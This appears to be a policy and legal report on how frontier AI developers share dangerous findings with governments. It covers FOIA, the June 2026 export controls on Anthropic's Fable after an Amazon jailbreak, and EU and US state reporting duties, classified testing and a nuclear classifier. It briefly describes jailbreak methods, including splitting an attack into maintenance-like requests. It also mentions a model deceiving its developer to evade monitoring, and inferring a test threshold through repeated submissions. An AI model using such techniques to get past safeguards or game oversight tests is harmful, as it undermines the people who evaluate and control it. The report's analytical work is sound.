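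Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act matters most to developers. It covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. In the leading case on voluntary submissions, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had given safety reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the understanding that the regulator would not publish them. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued to see them. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the regulator, holding that commercial information supplied voluntarily is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The judges reasoned that companies would otherwise stop supplying it.

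In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is necessary. A developer should therefore ask for a written promise, mark its report as confidential and avoid describing the same details at a conference.

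These steps should protect most of what a developer writes. CAISI's own test results are less protected from disclosure, because the agency produced them rather than obtaining them from the developer. CAISI could argue that the results reveal the developer's confidential information, or rely on the exemptions for classified material and internal deliberations. If the developer and CAISI work under a cooperative research and development agreement, the law also allows the agency to withhold commercially sensitive joint results for up to five years. A developer should find out whether its agreement takes that form.

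Other laws give stronger protection to particular kinds of material. A 1959 statute lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, so the same finding may be harder to obtain from the NSA than from NIST. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily submits to the Department of Homeland Security with the required written statement. The Act would cover a flaw in the software that runs a power grid but not the results of a biology trial.

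The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts cyber threat indicators from FOIA and restricts agencies from using them to regulate a company's lawful activities. The second protection is rarer and more useful, but both cover a developer's new report only if Congress has renewed the Act.

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold a record but does not by itself require it to. Before releasing the record, officials must normally warn the company and let it object, and the company can sue to stop the release. A separate law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The agency must also release any harmless part it can reasonably separate, so a requester might obtain a general conclusion even if the attack code stays secret.

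The Freedom of Information Act does not stop one federal agency from telling another about a finding, or stop either from acting against the company.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. US officials and UK AISI had also helped to test the safeguards.

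That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest account, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning. Amazon declined to discuss the conversations.

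Accounts of Friday, 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

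In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that the government's security agencies needed time to prepare for models that strong. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness". According to the source, the government would never have acted if Anthropic, instead of dismissing the jailbreak as an isolated problem, had moved to fix it or pause access.

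Trust between Anthropic and the government was already low. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. Later in the spring, the government approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was urging emergency export controls before Fable's launch, so the jailbreak may have prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

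Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that defenders ask AI to do this all the time and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

Later tests supported this view. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the comparison.

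Lawyers disagreed about the order's legal basis. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs an export licence. An analysis in Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical, because a person who types a question into Fable never receives the model itself. It also noted that Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries to justify an order covering foreigners from every country.

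Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote in a letter that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable.

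Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Fable had been offline for 18 days by Spencer Fane's count (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Fable returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

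### Whether companies will still come forward

By 12 June, several companies had warned the government about a model that anyone could use, and a careful investigation might have taken weeks. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of Mythos's abilities, waiting would have been a serious mistake. A government would also have little reason to collect warnings if it promised never to act on them.

The order punished Anthropic for a weakness that turned out to be minor, even though the company had announced its launch and let officials test its safeguards. Other developers could reasonably conclude that cooperation would not protect them and that even a small finding might cost them weeks of sales. One person told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after this. Companies may obey more readily but also keep fewer written records.

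But a developer may also lose sales by staying silent, because another company may report the weakness first. Amazon reported the jailbreak to the government, so Anthropic could not have kept it secret by saying nothing. Suppose a developer expects to lose 10 days of sales if it reports a weakness itself, and 18 if another company reports it first. On commercial grounds alone, it should report the weakness if it thinks the chance of another company doing so is above 10 in 18, or about 56%.

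That chance is high for a released model, which customers, cloud providers and rivals can all test, but close to zero for an unreleased model that only the developer's staff have seen. The episode may therefore have encouraged companies to report weaknesses in public products and discouraged them from reporting what their next models can do, which is what governments most need to know early.

Companies appear to have kept talking to the government afterwards. Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share its repaired safeguards for testing, hand over its reports on attackers before publication and join the clearinghouse. OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 since before the order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that officials asked the company to release the model only to government-approved partners. OpenAI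 agreed, but told staff that this was not its preferred long-term arrangement. In December, both companies took their cryptography discoveries to the government before announcing them. But the companies chose to share these findings, and outsiders cannot tell how many others they withheld.

OpenAI's experience suggests that early contact can lead to a negotiated delay instead of a sudden ban. This advantage is modest and depends on officials' goodwill. Hersman would make it more reliable by barring the government from using shared information to punish a company and by giving liability protection to companies that report in good faith. Such a rule should still let officials stop a dangerous release if they give the company their evidence and a chance to answer it.

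A shared scale of severity would also help. Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how hard it is to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria but perhaps higher on the third, since it needed little more than an ordinary request. Even with the scale, officials who looked mainly at ease of use could have reached a different verdict from Anthropic's. The companies drafting the scale also have an interest in how it weights the criteria.

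A developer does not have to wait for the scale. Before it contacts the government, it can test whether weaker models produce the same result, then send that comparison with the finding and a proposed fix. It should also arrange for CAISI to brief the officials who could restrict the model. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan mention CAISI in their accounts of how the government decided to act, although CAISI had the most experience testing such models of any office.

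## Filing confidential reports that the law requires

A developer that confides in a government voluntarily can choose what to tell it. The European Union and California limit that choice by requiring developers of the most capable models to file certain confidential reports, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. All three decide which developers must file partly by how much computation they used to train a model. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives the main thresholds as more than 10^25 calculations in the EU and more than 10^26 in the two states.

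Developers that follow the EU's code of practice file the finding itself, but officials in California and New York usually receive only a summary of a test result, and sometimes only what the developer has published.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have agreed to comply by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Meta declined to sign the code and must show in another way that it complies.

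Signatories send a safety and security model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put a model on the EU market. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It also provides all relevant test results, describes the tasks and scoring, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

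The report also outlines the developer's plans for improving the model over the next six months. Competition lawyers would want to keep such plans from rivals, so a developer should never reuse its EU file in an industry exchange.

The Code lets the developer redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws that apply to the developer require it. The developer must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

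Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act, on confidentiality, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, public and national security, and classified information. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must store it securely, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

The article does not specify how the AI Office should handle a dangerous biology transcript. It requires security clearances only for documents about certain high-risk systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities have developed. The Commission's general security rules cover EU classified information, but a company's report does not become classified just because it is dangerous. Under the Code, the AI Office chooses "a sufficiently secure channel". Before sending samples, a developer should ask who will read them and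 on what computer system.

Members of the public can request Commission documents under a separate law, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It can also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless a stronger public interest favors disclosure. Attack methods described in a developer's report are therefore better protected from release than test scores that would only embarrass the developer.

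Article 78 lets European authorities exchange information and warnings with each other. The Commission and member states may also pass confidential information to foreign regulators with which they have a confidentiality arrangement. Neither kind of sharing requires the developer's permission, so the developer lacks the veto it would have under originator control.

An analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 creates a structural imbalance, despite a rule that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement". Article 78 does not contain those words, although it does list effective implementation of the Act among the interests to protect. Secrecy hinders the AI Office less when a developer has signed the Code, because the Office receives the model report almost unredacted. A developer that has not signed can more easily argue that a request is not strictly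 necessary.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), so lawyers should work from the amended text. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, provides that text with the changes marked.

### California and New York

Since 1 January 2026, *California SB 53* (2025) has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious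 crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models. Most types of incident count only if they cause actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An alarming score on a biology test therefore does not count as a critical safety incident.

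SB 53 instead requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments in a public report when they release a model. They may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law does not require them to send it to the state, so the most dangerous details may never leave the company.

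New York's legislature adopted much of the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sends the reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. The office may also write rules that require additional reports.

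Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, but New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, although the requirement for them is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the summaries are open to the public. A court would probably reject this, since the exemption would otherwise protect nothing, but the legislature could easily correct the reference.

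Neither state's exemption binds federal agencies, so if California forwards an incident report to one, the Freedom of Information Act applies to the agency's copy.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| What developers file | Under the Code, full model reports, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Summaries of internal-use risk, and incident reports within 15 days | Summaries of internal-use risk, and incident reports within 72 hours |
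| Who may read it | The AI Office and, for some incidents, national authorities | Emergency Services; summaries only for staff with a specific need to know | The new office; summaries only for authorised staff |
| Protection from public requests | Exceptions in the general law on access to documents | Exempt | Exempt, with a doubtful cross-reference for summaries |
| Who may receive it next | Other EU authorities, and foreign regulators with a confidentiality arrangement | For incident reports, the legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | For both kinds of report, other government bodies |
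| Penalty for an official's leak | None in Article 78 | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act |

Officials who leak a report may still break other rules. EU officials owe a duty of professional secrecy, the Commission can discipline them, and a company can sue the EU for damages. California makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential information for money, and New York's ethics code forbids its officials to disclose such information. But the two states' AI laws punish only developers. A large developer that fails to file can be fined up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York, the fine can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

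Illinois will have a similar law from 1 January 2027. A year later, the state will require large developers to hire an independent auditor, who will see material that the state normally receives only in redacted form. METR notes that developers may make the auditor read this material on their premises, restrict copying and require a confidentiality agreement. The EU and the other two states could use the same precautions for their most dangerous material, since a regulator does not need its own copy of a transcript to check it.

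### One finding under three laws

Suppose the developer in the worked example has signed the EU's Code and launches its model in March 2027. The developer's findings are the volunteers' success rates, the stage at which the model helped them most, and one volunteer's jailbreak.

The AI Office receives the success rates, the task, the scoring method and the random samples. If the developer draws five transcripts from the 60 volunteers who used the unprotected model, there is about a 96% chance that at least one comes from the 27 who succeeded. That transcript could reveal the stage at which the model helped, and the developer may not replace it with a less revealing one. The developer must also include the jailbreak transcript if it would materially affect the AI Office's understanding of the risk. The whole file therefore needs as much protection as its most dangerous page.

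In California and New York, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment and the results. It can give the success rates but withhold the stage and the jailbreak to protect public safety. The quarterly summary will mention the trial only if the developer used the trial to assess risks from its own use of the model, such as an employee misusing the unprotected version.

Now suppose in May someone uses the jailbreak to make a toxin and seriously injures 60 people in a European city. Neither state's definition of an incident requires the harm to occur within its borders, so the developer has to report to all three authorities. New York's deadline comes first, 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. California and the AI Office allow 15 days, but the AI Office allows only 10 if anyone dies. If more people are in imminent danger, both states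 also require the developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

None of these first reports requires a full explanation of the cause. The two states ask for a short, plain description. The EU's initial report covers the harm, the known chain of events and the model's role, but the root-cause analysis can come later. The final EU report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. These rules largely address the FMF's concern about deadlines that force companies to guess.

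### When another government demands secrecy

A US agency might tell the developer before the launch that the critical stage is a national security matter and must not be disclosed to any foreign government. The Code allows the developer to remove the stage from its model report only if a national security law requires it. The wording is not limited to European laws, so an American one should count. A phone call from an official would not be enough, and a promise in a voluntary testing agreement probably would not be either. The developer should ask the agency to put its demand in writing and cite the law that requires it. That law may be an export control, because sending controlled technical information to Brussels can require a licence.

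After the attack in May, the developer would face a stricter rule, because the Code allows redactions in an incident report only where "other Union law" makes them necessary. An American order that justified omitting the stage from the model report would not justify omitting it from the incident report. If the stage helps explain the attack, the developer may be unable to obey both governments. Its best option is to tell the AI Office that American law prevents it from completing the report, and to ask the US agency to brief the Commission directly.

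California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The exception requires an actual contract, and some of CAISI's agreements are memoranda that may not qualify. New York's RAISE Act has no such exception. A valid federal law would override it, but a secrecy clause in a contract might not, so the same clause could excuse a developer from reporting in California but not in New York.

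European investigators could instead ask the developer to keep quiet while they look for the attacker. Neither state's law makes an exception for a foreign government's request. New York would still require the report within 72 hours and could then pass it to other government bodies. A developer can reduce the risk to the investigation by keeping the initial report short and asking the state to consult the investigators before forwarding it. California requires officials to "strongly consider" security risks when they pass reports on, while New York only permits them to.

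### Should sharing trigger a duty to report?

The Frontier Model Forum fears that a duty to report would keep companies quiet. It also thinks near misses and early warning signs are better shared through voluntary channels. If the law required a report for every such signal, officials might miss the serious ones, and companies might stop looking for the rest.

None of the three laws requires a report merely because a company has shared a finding. But a message can create a duty for the company that receives it. If a rival warns a developer that criminals used the developer's model in an attack, the deadline for reporting the incident starts to run because the developer now knows about it. Under the Code, news of a near miss involving a similar model can also oblige a signatory to update its own model report. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the company not hear such news, which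 would defeat the forum's purpose.

Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting the forum's messages but not the facts in them. A regulator could not demand the forum's records or use a warning as evidence against the company that sent it. The company that received the warning would still have to report an incident involving its own model, however it learned of the incident. If the law exempted the facts too, companies could hide an incident by discussing it in a forum first.

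Supporters of mandatory reporting reply that a purely voluntary system does not penalise developers for staying silent. California's legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", and New York's reached a similar conclusion. The California State Assembly's 2024 analysis of SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, cited an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees complained that companies had "weak obligations" to share what they knew about AI's risks. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public commitment by OpenAI to notify governments when a model crossed a danger threshold, although OpenAI already belonged to the FMF. OpenAI may have told officials privately, but outsiders could not hold it to doing so without a public commitment.

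The reply is strongest for findings that could delay a launch, because companies have the most reason to keep those to themselves. Yet the state laws do little about such findings, because these laws focus on incidents and internal use. The EU's model report covers the findings before they lead to harm, so it better addresses the problem of companies staying silent, but it also puts much more dangerous material in government hands.

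Companies may not file reports even when the law requires them to. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. Officials also cannot easily detect a report that nobody filed, and an employee who knows about it may be their best chance of finding out. California therefore protects employees who manage serious safety risks when they report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, and it exempts their reports from public records requests.

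Mandatory reports also do not replace exchanges between companies. None of the three laws requires officials to warn other developers about a finding, and the state laws list only government bodies as recipients of forwarded reports. In the worked example, the AI Office could have the jailbreak transcript on file while rivals' models remained vulnerable to the same technique.

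## Working with classified results and security clearances

A developer knows what is in the findings it reports to the EU or CAISI, but it may not learn what a government finds by testing its model in secret. Officials may discover that the model is dangerous and have no lawful way to tell the engineers who could make it safer.

### Who can classify a finding

In the United States, most classified information falls under a presidential order, currently Executive Order 13526 of 2009. The president, agency heads and officials they designate may classify information if they can describe how its release would damage national security. They label it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how severe the damage would be.

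The order covers only information that the government owns, controls, produces or commissions. A developer that pays for its own test and runs it on its own computers can therefore normally keep even an alarming result outside the classification system. If the developer works under a government contract, the contract may make the result government information. If an agency runs its own secret test on the model, the agency controls the score from the start. An analyst may combine a company's result with intelligence about attackers and classify the combination while the company's original report stays unclassified.

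Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can also forbid a patent applicant to disclose an invention. In 1978 the NSA used this power against George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had applied for a patent on a cipher device. The government withdrew the order within months, after protests.

Officials can also keep a finding quiet without classifying it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the two companies consulted officials "on what to disclose and when" and restricted access to their cryptography findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says the agency's effort to slow such work resembles a secret regulatory regime. An informal request lacks the declassification date and the procedure for challenging secrecy that a classified document normally has.

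### Why nuclear data is different

Congress restricted nuclear weapons data by statute in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which called the protected information Restricted Data. The history *Security Classification of Information* recounts that the Act moved atomic work from the Army to a civilian commission but kept the Manhattan Project's strict wartime controls.

The current definition of Restricted Data, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data the government has declassified or moved to another category. It makes no exception for data that a private company or its AI model produces, so people often call such data "born secret".

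New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the Energy Department's director of classification decides whether it is. But if a private party generated it without a government contract, only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can classify it, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal details. If a developer's model prints what looks like a bomb design, the safest course is to stop copying the output, lock up the files and ask the department's Office of Classification how to submit them securely. Emailing the files to an expert for a second opinion could spread classified information.

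Under the nuclear classification regulations, basic science and most civilian reactor technology are presumed to be unclassified, while detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material are presumed to be Restricted Data. Before classifying information, the director must consider whether it is already widely known and whether it would help another country or terrorists build a weapon. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director must not classify the information. Nobody may classify information to avoid embarrassment or to restrain competition.

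An AI model may also assemble a dangerous answer from harmless public sources. The U.S. government faced a similar problem with a human writer in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had used public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the appeals court never decided whether the government may suppress nuclear information that a private person has worked out independently.

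People with access to Restricted Data must not say whether suspected secrets in published sources are accurate, because confirmation can do more damage than the original publication. Similarly, an expert who tells an engineer without a clearance that the third step in a model's answer is wrong reveals something about the correct step. Developers can hire biologists to grade answers about pathogens, but they need the government's help to grade answers about nuclear bomb design.

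### What a developer needs in order to read a result

| Requirement | What it involves | A quicker option |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A government agency, or a contractor with a facility clearance, certifies that the company needs classified information | Settle this while negotiating the testing agreement |
| Facility clearance | The company shows who owns and controls it, appoints a security officer and obtains clearances for its top managers | Prepare the ownership records early |
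| Staff clearances | Employees disclose their history, finances and foreign contacts; investigators check the answers and officials decide | Hire people who already hold clearances |
| Secure room | The company builds a room with approved locks and alarms, and keeps phones out | Read the report at the agency |
| Approved computers | Staff open classified files only on machines that the government has approved and that have no link to the ordinary internet | Use the agency's machines |

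Despite its name, a facility clearance makes a company, not a particular building, eligible for access to classified information. A developer cannot nominate itself for one, so it should ask CAISI or the NSA whether a voluntary testing agreement establishes enough need. A company that only wants to read results can avoid the cost of a secure room by getting a clearance without permission to store classified material and sending two or three employees to read the results at the agency.

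Running a frontier model on a classified system is harder than reading a report on one, because the model needs many specialised chips and few classified systems have enough. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. The developer should expect any copy of its model installed in such an environment to stay there, along with the model's outputs.

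Staff clearances take the most time. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported that as of September 2026 an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took an average of 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance took 197 days. The 30-day government access period under Executive Order 14409 would end long before a new applicant was cleared to read classified material.

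Other official figures are lower because they cover only the investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, and 40 for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret. The backlog grew from 98,000 cases in January to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* reports that the council changed its government-wide average for Secret clearances in one quarter from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the revision. A developer should plan around the longer figures.

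Facility clearances may be quicker. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most industry clearances, aims to finish vetting 90% of companies within 14 days of receiving their paperwork. Companies with foreign owners may need extra safeguards. The Energy Department runs its own clearance system for nuclear secrets.

Someone who already holds a clearance can start much sooner. The council reports that moving such a person between organisations within the Pentagon takes up to two days. But it is hard to find people who have both a clearance and enough experience with AI models to understand the result.

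Foreign nationals cannot hold an ordinary US clearance, even if they are permanent residents. An agency can grant a foreign employee with rare expertise a limited authorisation, but it does not cover Top Secret information or Restricted Data. Naturalised citizens are eligible, and dual citizenship does not automatically disqualify someone. AI developers employ many foreign researchers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the person who best understands a model may be ineligible to read classified findings about its dangers. A developer should avoid making one foreign employee the only expert on a critical safeguard.

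### How Anthropic built a nuclear classifier without weapons data

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Its staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment. Unlike Anthropic's staff, they knew what a correct answer looked like, so the NNSA had to find a way to help the company without explaining everything it had learned.

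Government officials gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

Anthropic could not show the NNSA how the classifier handled real conversations without exposing its users' data, so it took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels for these prompts, and Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the test.

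Anthropic reports that in preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. About 73% of the prompts must therefore have been harmful, so a set of 300 would have contained only about 80 harmless ones. Even if the classifier flagged none of those 80, its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%.

Even a low false-positive rate matters because most people who discuss nuclear topics mean no harm. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 nuclear conversations are harmful, and the classifier catches about 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

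Anthropic saw false alarms after it began using the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who had not known it was running. This is encouraging, but the testers used deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful spy would avoid.

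Anthropic gained a working safeguard without seeing the NNSA's weapons data or sharing its users' conversations. Anthropic still depends on the NNSA to notice if a new model can help with nuclear weapons in a way that the warning signs don't cover. Anthropic has not published what the year of testing showed about Claude's nuclear abilities.

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. The Forum now lists nuclear risk among its workstreams, but there is apparently no public confirmation that another developer has adopted the classifier. Other developers would probably each need the NNSA's help with testing, because their models and users differ from Anthropic's.

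### The classified cyber test

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create the classified cyber test and set its threshold, but assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Readers disagree about how much power this gives the director. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, believes that the director also decides when to share results, according to his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The order is unclear about who decides when to share results, so a developer should ask before submitting a model.

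A developer that asks whether its model is covered will presumably be told at least yes or no, but the order does not guarantee a score, an explanation or a chance to object. When the administration finished designing the tests in August, a White House official did not immediately explain how the administration would report results or what it would measure, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

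The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may be unable to tell in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that the NSA can label a model even if its developer stays out of the programme. The order attaches no legal duty to the label, but the export controls of June 2026 give developers reason to care what officials think of their models.

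The NSA also wants to use the abilities it tests. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The article also cites New York Times reporting that the agency was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos, partly to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. If a test reveals a new method of attack, the NSA may want to keep it for its own operations, while the developer would want to block it.

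### When engineers cannot read the result

Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into a widely used router through a flaw that only the agency knew about. The developer's engineers learn that the model is covered, but not whether it found the flaw itself, wrote unusually good attack code or kept trying for longer than earlier models. They may restrict all security work, which would hurt defenders, or strengthen the wrong safeguard. They also cannot challenge a mistake like the setup error in UK AISI's cyber range.

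| Remedy | What the developer gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared liaison staff | A few employees can read the full result and question the testers | They cannot explain it to their colleagues, and even their choice of which safeguard to fix may reveal something |
| Releasable summary | Engineers receive a description they can act on | An official who may not know the system decides which details they need |
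| Pass/fail answer | A quick result that reveals little | Engineers don't learn what to repair |
| Synthetic test items | Engineers can run the tests themselves as often as they like | The items may miss the real danger, and a model may learn them without becoming safer |

A developer can work out the threshold from pass/fail answers alone if it asks often enough. It could submit weaker and stronger versions of a model and halve the range of possible thresholds each time, so five answers would narrow the range to one thirty-second of its original size. An agency therefore has a reason to limit repeat tests, although engineers need at least one to check a repair.

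Agencies often put a releasable summary below a "tear line", a marked line in a classified report. The text below it has a lower classification, or none, and in paper reports the reader could literally tear it off. An invented example for a cyber test might read:

> UNCLASSIFIED BELOW THIS LINE. The developer may show this text to all its employees, including foreign nationals, but may not publish it.
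>
> We tested Model X in March 2027, with and without its safeguards. Without them, it met the threshold for a covered frontier model, mainly because it could move from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Its ability to find new software flaws did not affect our decision. With safeguards on, the model gave the same help in about 10% of attempts, usually when we divided the task into requests that looked like routine network maintenance. We recommend checking how the safeguards handle long series of such requests. We attach 40 artificial tasks for this purpose and will repeat our test one time after the repair.

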